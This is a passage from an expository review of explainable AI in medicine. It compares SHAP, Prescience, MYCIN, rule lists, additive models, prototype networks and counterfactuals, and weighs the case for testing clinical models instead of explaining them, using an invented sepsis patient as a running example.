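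RETAIN's explanations did not make it less accurate. Such comparisons often use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. RETAIN reached 0.87, the same as a standard network without this form of explanation, while a logistic regression that ignored the order of visits reached 0.79.

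RETAIN's contribution scores come from the model's own formula, so they need no separate approximation. But they treat the attention weights as fixed, even though a different record would change those weights. In other networks that mix information from across the input before calculating the weights, a large weight is even harder to interpret.

### Written reasoning

For the man on the ward, a language model might write that his raised lactate, fast pulse and fever suggest sepsis, that his normal blood pressure counts against it, and that a slight fever is common two days after an operation. Like a feature attribution, this text lets the doctor notice that the salbutamol is missing and revise her view of the risk. Amann and colleagues likewise treat natural-language and visual explanations as two ways to show how different factors contributed to a recommendation.

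Prose can connect findings with each other and with medical knowledge, whereas a SHAP chart only lists numbers. But SHAP values must add up to the prediction, and no similar formula forces the text to match the computation behind the answer. Abgrall and colleagues consider explanations from generative AI hard to check because the models are very complex, companies restrict access to their inner workings and researchers lack clear benchmarks.

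### A test with anaesthetists

An early medical study of hypoxaemia helped make SHAP attractive. Hypoxaemia is a harmful fall in blood oxygen that can occur during surgery under general anaesthesia, and monitors show the fall only once it has begun. According to the University of Washington (2018), anaesthetists told the researchers that a prediction alone would not be enough and that they wanted to know why a patient was at risk.

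Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017; final journal version 2018), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, built Prescience from the records of about 53,000 operations at two hospitals. Prescience uses information available at the start of an operation to predict the risk of hypoxaemia at any time during it. As the operation goes on, it uses new information to predict the risk in the next five minutes. It displays SHAP values beside each prediction.

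The display uses odds instead of percentage points, so the contributions multiply. In one example, a high body mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4 and other factors by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplies them by 0.75. Together they raise the odds to about 2.4 times normal. An anaesthetist cannot change the patient's weight during the operation but can adjust the ventilator. Supporters see this as the practical value of a local explanation. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control account for about 20% of the predicted risk.

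Showing the factors behind a prediction should also help an anaesthetist recognise when the prediction depends on the care patients usually receive. The hypoxaemia model learned from patients whose anaesthetists were already working to prevent the condition, so it may predict a low risk for a patient because anaesthetists normally step in at that point.

To test Prescience, the researchers replayed recorded operations to five anaesthetists, who estimated the risk at the start of 198 operations and at 523 moments during operations. Each anaesthetist had help from Prescience in about half the cases. Some had help with one half and the others with the other half, so nobody saw the same case both with and without help.

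| AUC | Start of operation | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthetists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The gains are large and unlikely to be due to chance. The university described them as improvements of 16% and 12%, which correspond to differences in AUC, not shares of patients. Lundberg and colleagues also estimated that Prescience could help anaesthetists anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States. That figure is much less certain, because it assumes that anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of episodes and extrapolates from five people's results to 30 million operations.

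The study did not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, because the anaesthetists always saw both in the cases with help. They might have improved just as much with the prediction alone, since Prescience was far more accurate than they were and moving towards its estimates would have helped anyone. Testing this would have required a third set of cases, with the prediction but no explanation.

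There is also no sign in the results that the anaesthetists used the explanations to correct the system. With its help they did worse than Prescience alone, and Lundberg and colleagues conclude that when the anaesthetists departed from its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. But this is not a fair test of the case for explanations, because the anaesthetists saw only recorded data and could not examine the patient, watch the surgeon or draw on anything else that the system lacked. A doctor at the bedside has that extra knowledge, and supporters of local explanations expect her to compare it with the explanation.

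SHAP has become the dominant method for explaining prediction models in anaesthesia, according to Wang, Song and Wang (2026) in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. They also report that hospitals have adopted few of these models at the bedside.

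## The case for systems that use rules or similar cases

SHAP and Grad-CAM explain models that nobody can read directly. Some researchers think hospitals should avoid such models for serious decisions whenever a readable one performs as well. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong for some patients. If it matched the model every time, the hospital could use the explanation instead of the model. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, a doctor cannot tell whether her patient is among the other 10%. She therefore cannot rely on the explanation, and Rudin thinks she then has no good reason to trust the model either.

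This argument fits LIME, which approximates the model with a simpler formula, better than SHAP, whose values always add up to the prediction. But Rudin also objects that explanations often leave out too much, and this applies to SHAP, which does not show how much of a prediction depends on a combination of inputs. For images, Rudin gives the example of a husky with two heat maps that look almost the same, although one shows the evidence that it is a husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute.

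Her alternative is an interpretable model, whose own calculation is the explanation. What "interpretable" means depends on the task. For patient records it often means using few inputs, and for images it can mean comparing a new image with known examples.

### MYCIN

Doctors could already question a program about its reasoning in the 1970s. MYCIN, a system from Stanford University, asked a doctor about a patient with a serious infection, worked out which bacteria were likely and recommended treatment. According to *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, one part of it ran the consultation, another explained it, and a third let specialists update the system's knowledge. That knowledge included several hundred rules, such as this one:

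IF the organism is Gram-negative and round, THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

"Gram-negative" describes how the bacteria react to a standard laboratory dye. The 0.8 is a measure of how strongly the experts believed the conclusion and does not come from counting patients.

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation with MYCIN. When the program prompted the doctor to enter whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN displayed the rule it was evaluating and explained that the information would help determine the organism's category. It had already established that the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient had also caught it outside hospital, this would be evidence that the organism belonged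 to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN displayed the next rule in the chain, which used the category to identify the organism.

The HOW command let the doctor ask how MYCIN had established a fact. When the doctor asked how it had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it displayed another rule. When the doctor asked the same about the Gram stain, it showed that the doctor had entered that result. MYCIN could produce these explanations because it kept a record of every goal, the rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had worked. HOW moved down this record, while WHY moved up it. MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by showing what had stopped the relevant rules from applying.

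These answers came from the same rules that produced the advice, so MYCIN needed no second method to explain it. However, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that MYCIN's rules link findings directly to conclusions, without the knowledge of disease that justifies the link. A doctor could therefore see that MYCIN had used the rule about infections caught outside hospital, but not why such an infection should suggest gut bacteria.

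MYCIN never came into routine use, and its developers wanted to know what doctors would accept. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a survey of 146 physicians, who rated 15 requirements for a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its advice came first, at 1.42. The physicians did not demand perfection, rating never making a wrong diagnosis at −0.45 and never making a mistake in treatment at −0.25. Simulating a physician's thought processes scored 0.64, which suggests that they cared more about getting an explanation than about whether the program reasoned as they did.

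Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate. Of the 146 people surveyed, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, so the sample favoured people interested in the subject. The questionnaire also had no item about being told how often the program was wrong, or for which patients. The physicians surveyed therefore wanted explanations more than perfection, but the survey did not compare their desire for explanations with their desire for facts about performance.

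### Rule lists and points scores

Experts wrote MYCIN's rules by hand. Newer programs learn short lists of rules from patient records. An invented list for sepsis might read:

1. IF lactate is above 2 and systolic blood pressure is below 100, predict high risk.
2. ELSE IF lactate is above 2 and heart rate is above 110, predict high risk.
3. ELSE predict low risk.

The program starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. The man on the surgical ward has normal blood pressure, a raised lactate and a heart rate of 115, so the second rule applies to him. His doctor can read the whole model in three lines and see what it would predict for any other patient.

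CORELS, one of the programs Rudin describes, searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Using court data from Florida, CORELS found three rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors.

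A points score works in a similar way, but adds up evidence instead of stopping at one rule. Doctors have designed hundreds of these scores by hand. RiskSLIM, another program, learns them from data by looking for whole-number points that predict well while using few factors. Rudin reports that one of her collaborators had spent months trying to build a score by hand before RiskSLIM helped him with the task. An invented score for sepsis could look like this:

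| Finding | Points | Points for the man on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate above 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Heart rate above 110 | 1 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure below 100 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 |

A formula converts the total into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(3.4 − total))

Totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to risks of about 3%, 8%, 20% and 40%. If the doctor suspects that salbutamol has raised both the man's lactate and his heart rate, she can take off all three points, which lowers his estimated risk from about 40% to about 3%. She can't tell from the score whether the drug is responsible, but she can see how much the estimate changes if it is. She could not do the same subtraction with SHAP values, because leaving out an input can change the prediction by more or less than its SHAP value. Rudin considers being able to make such corrections a major advantage of readable models, because people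 often know something that is not in the data and have to decide how far to adjust the prediction.

Rudin calls it a myth that such simple models must be less accurate, at least for data such as diagnoses and laboratory results, where each input already means something. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team much more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed problems in the data that they could then correct.

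She also gives a general reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. A limited set of data usually allows many different models that predict almost equally well, and the larger this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This conjecture is plausible but unproven, and finding the simple model can be very hard. There are also counterexamples in medicine, such as Choi and colleagues' test on heart failure records, in which the neural networks were clearly more accurate than a logistic regression.

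Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A hospital could then judge whether any extra accuracy is worth the loss of readability.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

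The best-known argument for readable models comes from a US project in the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

One of the less accurate models learned rules, including one that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls taking the rule to the project's doctors. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This treatment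 worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

The prediction was correct for patients who received that care, but the hospitals wanted to use it to decide who should receive care. A model that had learned this pattern might lead them to send people with asthma home.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, for example, the network might rate them as low risk too. The team therefore chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

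About two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used an additive model:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

In logistic regression each f is a straight line, but in an additive model it can be a curve of almost any shape. The curve for age is flat up to 50, rises slowly until about 66 and then climbs steeply until 90. A few terms combine two inputs, and the program displays these as coloured grids. To get a patient's prediction, the program looks up one value on each curve or grid and adds them.

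Caruana and colleagues compared this model with others on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Boosted trees | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Additive model with pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

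Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The comparison left out neural networks, but Caruana considers the additive model as accurate on the pneumonia data as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

The additive model had also learned the asthma pattern, but this time a graph showed it. Other graphs suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the risk, patterns the rule-based model had not revealed in the 1990s. The heart rate curve exposed a different kind of problem, which was that the records gave a rate of zero for 91% of patients because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

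To correct the error, developers can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions overall. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data before training would not solve the problem, presumably because the model would learn part of the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing. He recommends keeping the input, checking what the model has learned about it and then editing the model.

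Ordinary accuracy testing would probably have missed this error. The patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a low predicted risk for people with asthma would have counted as correct. The case is therefore strong evidence that someone should inspect a model before a hospital uses it, but weaker evidence that doctors on the ward need a readable model, because the error was found by developers and doctors reviewing the model as a whole. A post hoc explanation might also have exposed the error. Rudin herself writes that even an explanation of an opaque model would have revealed a similar flaw, in a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images.

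The repair also depended on medical judgement, because the data contained too little about people with asthma who went without intensive treatment to show how high their risk was. The graphs describe associations, so their shapes can change when developers add or remove other inputs.

Large models are also difficult to review. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a team can review in an afternoon. The hospital readmission model has more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues accept that this is too many for experts to examine carefully, and instead rank the terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top items included 40 hospital stays in all and 19 in the past year. The list resembles a SHAP chart, although its numbers come straight from the model's formula. A doctor can use it for one patient, but people are unlikely to read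 thousands of graphs to find another error like the one about asthma.

### Learning from similar patients

A case-based system stores earlier cases with their outcomes, retrieves those most similar to the new patient, and adapts their treatments. For example, if the most similar patient recovered on a certain antibiotic, the system might suggest a lower dose of it because the new patient has weak kidneys. Many systems only retrieve similar cases and leave the doctor to adapt the treatment.

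For the man on the surgical ward, a simple system might compare only heart rate and lactate. If his lactate is 3.0, his distance from an earlier patient could be

distance = √[ ((heart rate − 115) / 10)² + ((lactate − 3.0) / 0.5)² ]

Dividing by 10 and 0.5 makes a difference of 10 beats a minute count as much as a difference of 0.5 in lactate. The system might then retrieve these five invented patients:

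| Heart rate | Lactate | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 3.0 | 0.3 | No sepsis; dehydrated, recovered with fluids |
| 112 | 3.2 | 0.5 | Sepsis; the bowel was leaking |
| 109 | 3.0 | 0.6 | No sepsis; had taken salbutamol |
| 115 | 3.4 | 0.8 | Sepsis from pneumonia |
| 121 | 3.4 | 1.0 | No sepsis; bleeding after the operation |

Two of the five developed sepsis, so the system would put his risk at 40%. A feature attribution would only divide that 40% between lactate and heart rate. The cases also show what happened to people with similar results, and they remind the doctor to check his abdomen for a leak and ask about salbutamol.

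The retrieved cases are poor evidence for the 40% itself, though. With two events in five patients, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. The outcomes also reflect the treatment those patients received, so the asthma problem can recur. If doctors gave early antibiotics to every patient similar to this man, the retrieved cases might make his condition seem harmless.

Which patients the system shows depends on how it defines similarity. The formula ignores age, medication and the type of operation, which a surgeon might think more important than a small difference in heart rate. Changing the two divisors could bring up five other patients, with different outcomes.

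It also matters whether the system uses the cases to make its prediction. If it calculates 40% from these five patients, the cases show how it reached that figure. If a neural network makes the prediction and a separate search then finds patients who look similar, the cases are a post hoc explanation and may have little to do with the network's calculation.

Pathologists can use the same approach with images of tissue. A digital slide is usually too large for a neural network to process at once, so the program cuts it into small tiles, and the network turns each tile into a list of numbers. Tiles that look alike should get similar lists. The program then finds the stored biopsies whose numbers are closest and displays them with their confirmed diagnoses. A pathologist can judge by eye whether the match makes sense. The network may have matched two slides because their laboratories used the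 same shade of dye, when she cares about the shape of the glands. Letting her mark the part of the slide that matters can help, but it does not guarantee that the network compares the right feature.

### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built comparison with examples into the classifier itself. Their network, ProtoPNet, learns a set of prototypes, each of which corresponds to a small patch of a training image. It first turns a new image into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, with a list of numbers for each cell. Then it measures the squared distance d² between each cell and each prototype and converts it into a similarity score:

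similarity = log [ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

Here ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. The score rises as the distance gets smaller. For each prototype, the network keeps the score of the best-matching cell and multiplies it by a weight. It then adds up the results for each possible class.

Chen and colleagues showed this with photographs of birds. For one red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 for similarity to a prototype of that species' head, and the wing scored 4.4 for similarity to a wing prototype. These scores help determine the classification, so the display shows part of the actual calculation. During training, the program moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a real image of the same class, so it can show the user a real example.

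The change can lower accuracy on images, but it doesn't always. When Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six standard networks, the results ranged from 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the original network to 2.9 points more accurate. Combining three prototype networks brought accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best systems at the time. But each network started with 10 prototypes for each of 200 species, so three combined could have up to 6,000, too many for anyone to review.

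Medical tasks often have fewer classes. *IAIA-BL* (2021) adapted ProtoPNet to breast masses on mammograms, where the edge of a mass helps radiologists judge whether it is cancerous. Its prototypes represent sharp, blurred and spiky edges. Radiologists marked the relevant areas on some images, and training penalised the network for relying on other areas. According to *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), the final version had 11 prototypes, few enough for a radiologist to look through them all. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) reports that XProtoNet, a related network for chest X-rays, matched or beat the best existing results for 14 diseases on a public dataset.

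Even so, a radiologist can interpret only the last stage of such a network. The earlier layers, which turn the image into numbers, are as opaque as in any other neural network. As *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes, ProtoPNet displays each match as a heat map over the image. The heat map shows which area resembles the prototype but not in what respect. Two masses might match because of their spiky edges or because both images are unusually bright. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, address this by showing several patches for each prototype, so users can look for what the patches have in common. Separate tests are needed to check whether the displayed patches match what the network compares.

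### Rules and counterfactuals from a separate method

A rule on the screen may come from a model that does not use rules. Anchors, a post hoc method, searches for conditions under which an opaque model's prediction rarely changes. For the man on the ward, it would make many copies of his record, keep his raised lactate and fast pulse, vary everything else and run the model on each copy. If nearly all the copies still received a high risk, it would display the rule "IF lactate is above 2 and heart rate is above 110, THEN high risk."

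This Anchors rule is almost word for word the second rule in the invented rule list, but the doctor learns much less from it. It covers only patients who meet its conditions, while the rule list covers every patient. Someone with a normal lactate might still be at high risk for a reason that isn't in the Anchors rule. The rule also holds only for most of the copies the program happened to try.

Brown and colleagues used Anchors to explain predictions that a patient would deteriorate. One rule had four conditions, for lactate, oxygen supply, breathing rate and heart rate. Of 38 clinicians, 32 preferred a short list of the most important conditions to the full list. That is understandable on a busy ward, but a shortened rule may no longer be true. Without heart rate, the man's rule would have only one condition, and the model might give a low risk to many patients who meet it.

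A counterfactual explanation instead gives a small change to the inputs that would alter the prediction. In the earlier example, a normal lactate would have lowered the man's risk to 20%, so an alert set at 30% would not have gone off. Brown and colleagues' method replaced inputs with values from other patients until the risk fell below the threshold, which required changing three to five inputs in each case.

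There are usually several such changes, and the doctor may see only one. A slower pulse together with a lower temperature might also have cancelled the man's alert. Rudin doubts that counterfactuals are enough for serious decisions, partly because they don't help people take account of information outside the data. A doctor who suspects salbutamol wants to know the risk with both a normal lactate and a normal pulse, which this counterfactual does not give her. With the points score, she can work out the risk for any combination herself.

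### What perfusionists preferred

*Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (Seelam, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for showing clinicians a readable path to a recommendation. The study involved eight perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during operations. Four of them compared three ways of explaining a recommendation: a decision tree of yes-or-no checks, a table of probabilities for different actions, and a counterfactual. They preferred the tree, which one said "allows me to construct my own decision making as well".

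Four people are too few to establish a general preference, and Brown and colleagues' clinicians rated feature attributions above rules. The perfusionists also did not see a working AI system. Experts on the research team wrote the recommendations and drew the trees by hand, so the trees were probably clearer than those a program would learn from data. Seelam and colleagues did not measure whether trees led to better decisions. The participants also asked for branches more complex than yes or no, which would make a tree harder to follow during an operation.

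## The case for testing models instead of explaining them

Some researchers think the doctor on the surgical ward should rely on a sepsis model if careful testing has shown that it works, without needing a feature attribution or a readable model. They compare this to prescribing drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this position in 2019. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) and found that London had become a figurehead for one side of the debate. They saw no consensus and no movement towards one.

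### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London's first premise is that medicine often lacks the kind of explanation people want from AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilizes mood. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, but treats these examples as the best objection to its argument.

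London's second premise is that careful tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. He also points out that a less accurate test harms patients, because it misses disease or leads to needless treatment. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because doctors can understand it therefore needs evidence of a benefit that outweighs this known harm.

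McCoy, Brenna and colleagues, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, reach a similar conclusion from evidence-based medicine, which ranks evidence by how well a study guards against bias. Randomised trials rank near the top and expert opinion at the bottom. Reasoning from mechanisms ranks low because it has misled doctors. Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats seemed likely to protect people after a heart attack, but they increased deaths. Paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery all work, although their mechanisms are partly unclear. McCoy and colleagues therefore value explanations only as a means to better performance and trust.

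*OASIS +*, which presents a model for predicting deaths in hospital, describes how such a test might work. Researchers would randomly choose which patients' doctors could see the model's results. *OASIS +* argues that hospitals should adopt the model if the patients whose doctors could see the results do better than the others.

London also addresses the pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as low risk. He argues that its prediction was correct under usual care, and that the mistake was using it, without first testing it for that purpose, to decide who could safely go home. This is a fair account of the error, but finding it through a trial would have been dangerous, because hospitals would have had to send people with asthma home.

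### Objections to post hoc explanations

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations can do damage, which would be a reason for hospitals not to add them even to a model they have tested. Such explanations can misrepresent the model and may give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how it works. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation. People tend to turn explanations into a story, which can make them overconfident. After an accident, an approximate account of the model's reasoning may mislead investigators.

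Babic and colleagues add that a legal duty to explain predictions could keep the most accurate models for images or genetic data off the market, because these are hard to approximate. Blackman and Veerapen put a similar point mathematically. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so

best accuracy among explainable models ≤ best accuracy among all models

This is true but of limited use to a hospital, which chooses among a few existing products. It is also not an argument against adding SHAP to a model already in use, because SHAP does not change the predictions.

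Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, also writing in 2021, object that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model but leaves the viewer to guess why. If the colour covers the base of the man's left lung, the network may have responded to pneumonia, to the edge of his heart or to the way the machine took the picture. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia may assume that the network responded to it too. Ghassemi and colleagues consider thorough validation, both where a model was developed and elsewhere, a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations.

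*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that these explanations only approximate the model, but argues that they can still give doctors a working understanding of it, help them justify decisions and make doctor and AI more accurate together. Blackman and Veerapen do not think clinical AI has to be explainable, but they too reject the idea that a simplified explanation is worthless. They point out that all medical science simplifies the body and still explains a good deal. The disagreement is therefore partly about the evidence on how closely the explanations match the model and whether doctors who see them make better decisions.

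### How a model differs from a drug

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that the comparison between testing models and testing drugs is weakened because a model's inputs depend on local equipment, patients and habits, while a tablet contains the same compound in every hospital. Researchers often apply drug trial results to patients outside the trial, although they disagree about how far this is justified. A model, however, may lose accuracy even at another hospital in the same city. Grote's example is a program that detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, the program could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

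Changes in practice can have the same effect. Suppose a hospital measures lactate only when a doctor is worried, and a sepsis model learns to associate the presence of a lactate result, whatever its value, with danger. If the hospital then starts measuring lactate in every patient, the model will overestimate many patients' risk, even though neither the software nor the disease has changed.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the model and its training data, and that an explanation does not make a model work in more places. That is correct for the Thai hospital, where the problem was poor lighting and a heat map would not have fixed it. The difference between drugs and models therefore strongly supports repeated testing but only weakly supports explanations. One successful trial cannot show that a model works everywhere, so hospitals would have to test it repeatedly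 on their own patients.

Babic and colleagues use the drug comparison differently. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug but trust it because the FDA has approved it and other experts have examined it. Babic and colleagues think doctors could trust medical AI on the same basis. But this trust is only as good as the evidence the regulator requires. Most AI devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial.

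### Three devices out of 1,357

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. A program collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries, and reviewers checked them by hand. The team also searched a database of medical papers for studies of patients' health.

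| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial with patients' health as its main measure | 3 | 0.2% |

The last row covers the three trials whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to manage daily activities. Of the other 31 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit, and three measured processes such as workflow. Nine of the 34 trials had fewer than 100 participants, and four used past data, although the paper's summary describes all 34 as prospective. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials.

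Three is the number of devices whose trials set out to measure patients' health, whatever the results, and it is probably too low. The program could find a registration number only if an FDA summary contained it, so it could easily miss a trial that a university ran after the device went on sale. It would also miss studies that makers keep private. But even ten times as many devices would be only about 2% of the total. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not count trials of devices without AI, so the figures do not show that AI is worse than other medical technology. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports the team's caution that a lack of public evidence does not prove the FDA is neglecting its job, because the agency also monitors devices in ways clinicians cannot see.

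A trial's main measure matters because a device can improve a number on a monitor without improving anyone's health. The Hypotension Prediction Index warns anaesthetists that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall. Low blood pressure can harm the kidneys. Abgrall and colleagues cite the index as a tool whose speed and efficiency may matter more than an explanation, since its output has no simple physiological meaning. *Year in Review 2025* describes a randomised pilot trial of 150 lung surgery patients. Those treated using the index had fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure, but 5 of 75 developed kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 in the other group.

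That trial had only eight cases of kidney injury, too few to rule out a benefit or a harm. *Acumen™ hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension* reports a larger, nonrandomized comparison. Patients treated with the index spent a median of 9 minutes with low blood pressure, compared with 15 minutes for other patients. Kidney injury developed in about 14% of patients treated with the index and 15% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

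Measuring effects on health takes many patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose trials of at least 2,000 people after a device is cleared. Suppose 5% of patients die without a model and 4% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about

7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700 patients

or more than 13,000 in all. A trial with 2,000 would usually miss the difference, although it would save ten lives in every thousand patients. The software may also have changed by the time the trial ends.

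London's position therefore requires evidence that barely exists. A doctor who used only AI devices with proven benefits for patients would have to refuse almost all of them. If she treated FDA clearance as sufficient, she would be trusting these devices as much as drugs that have been through trials, which most of the devices have not. Tests of accuracy are more common and can still prevent harm. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a test in which an earlier version of the Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

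### One doubtful prediction

If a large trial had shown that a sepsis model saves lives, the doctor on the surgical ward would have good reason to take its alerts seriously, but she would still have to decide what to do about a man whose asthma drug may have raised his lactate and heart rate. Grote compares this to the old problem in medicine that a trial measures a treatment's average effect and may not settle what is best for one patient. The trial may have included too few patients like this man to affect its result. Grote also worries that London's approach leaves doctors with little to do except defer to the model.

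Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor should treat an opaque model like a clinical guideline, as one source of advice to weigh against everything else she knows. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors depart from guidelines when a patient's situation calls for it. A doctor who knows that the model uses lactate and heart rate but has no input for salbutamol can suspect that its prediction of 40% is too high, even without an explanation of that prediction.

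However, she would not know how much too high the man's predicted risk is, because she could not tell whether those two inputs account for most of it or only a little. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and run the model again. She could enter a normal lactate and a normal pulse and see what risk the model gives. This would be more useful to her than a list of SHAP values, and it needs no approximation of the model. But it would still be information about one prediction, so by suggesting it, Babic and colleagues concede that she needs more than average accuracy.

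### What law and patients may demand

European law gives patients some claim to an explanation, but lawyers disagree about how much. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to inform people about automated decisions, but according to Blackman and Veerapen, the passage that mentions a right to an explanation is not binding. Abgrall and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but does not prescribe explanation methods. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that European fundamental rights rule out opaque systems that make clinical decisions on their own, but not those that advise a doctor.

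Patients may care more about accuracy than about explanations. Abgrall and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public put accuracy above explanation in medical decisions such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explanation more in settings such as criminal justice. Consent to treatment has also never required patients to understand how a drug works, only its risks and benefits. Some ethicists reply that a patient with a serious diagnosis deserves to hear how the doctor arrived at it. A doctor can often give those reasons from scans and blood tests, but not if a model's output is the main evidence.

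Decisions about who receives scarce treatment are different because a patient who is refused has an interest in checking and challenging the reasons. If a model's estimate of kidney damage determines who gets one of a few dialysis machines, proof that the model is accurate on average does not give the patient those reasons. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explainability in such cases. Babic and colleagues would go further and use an interpretable model from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

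### Explanations for developers

Supporters of testing also accept that explanations help the people who build models. Babic and colleagues think researchers can use them to form hypotheses and improve a system. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Ghassemi, want experts to certify AI systems by checking their performance instead of explaining their outputs afterwards, but they still consider explanation tools useful for debugging. A developer can follow up a suspicious heat map by altering the image or running the model on hundreds of other images, which a radiologist with a patient waiting cannot do.

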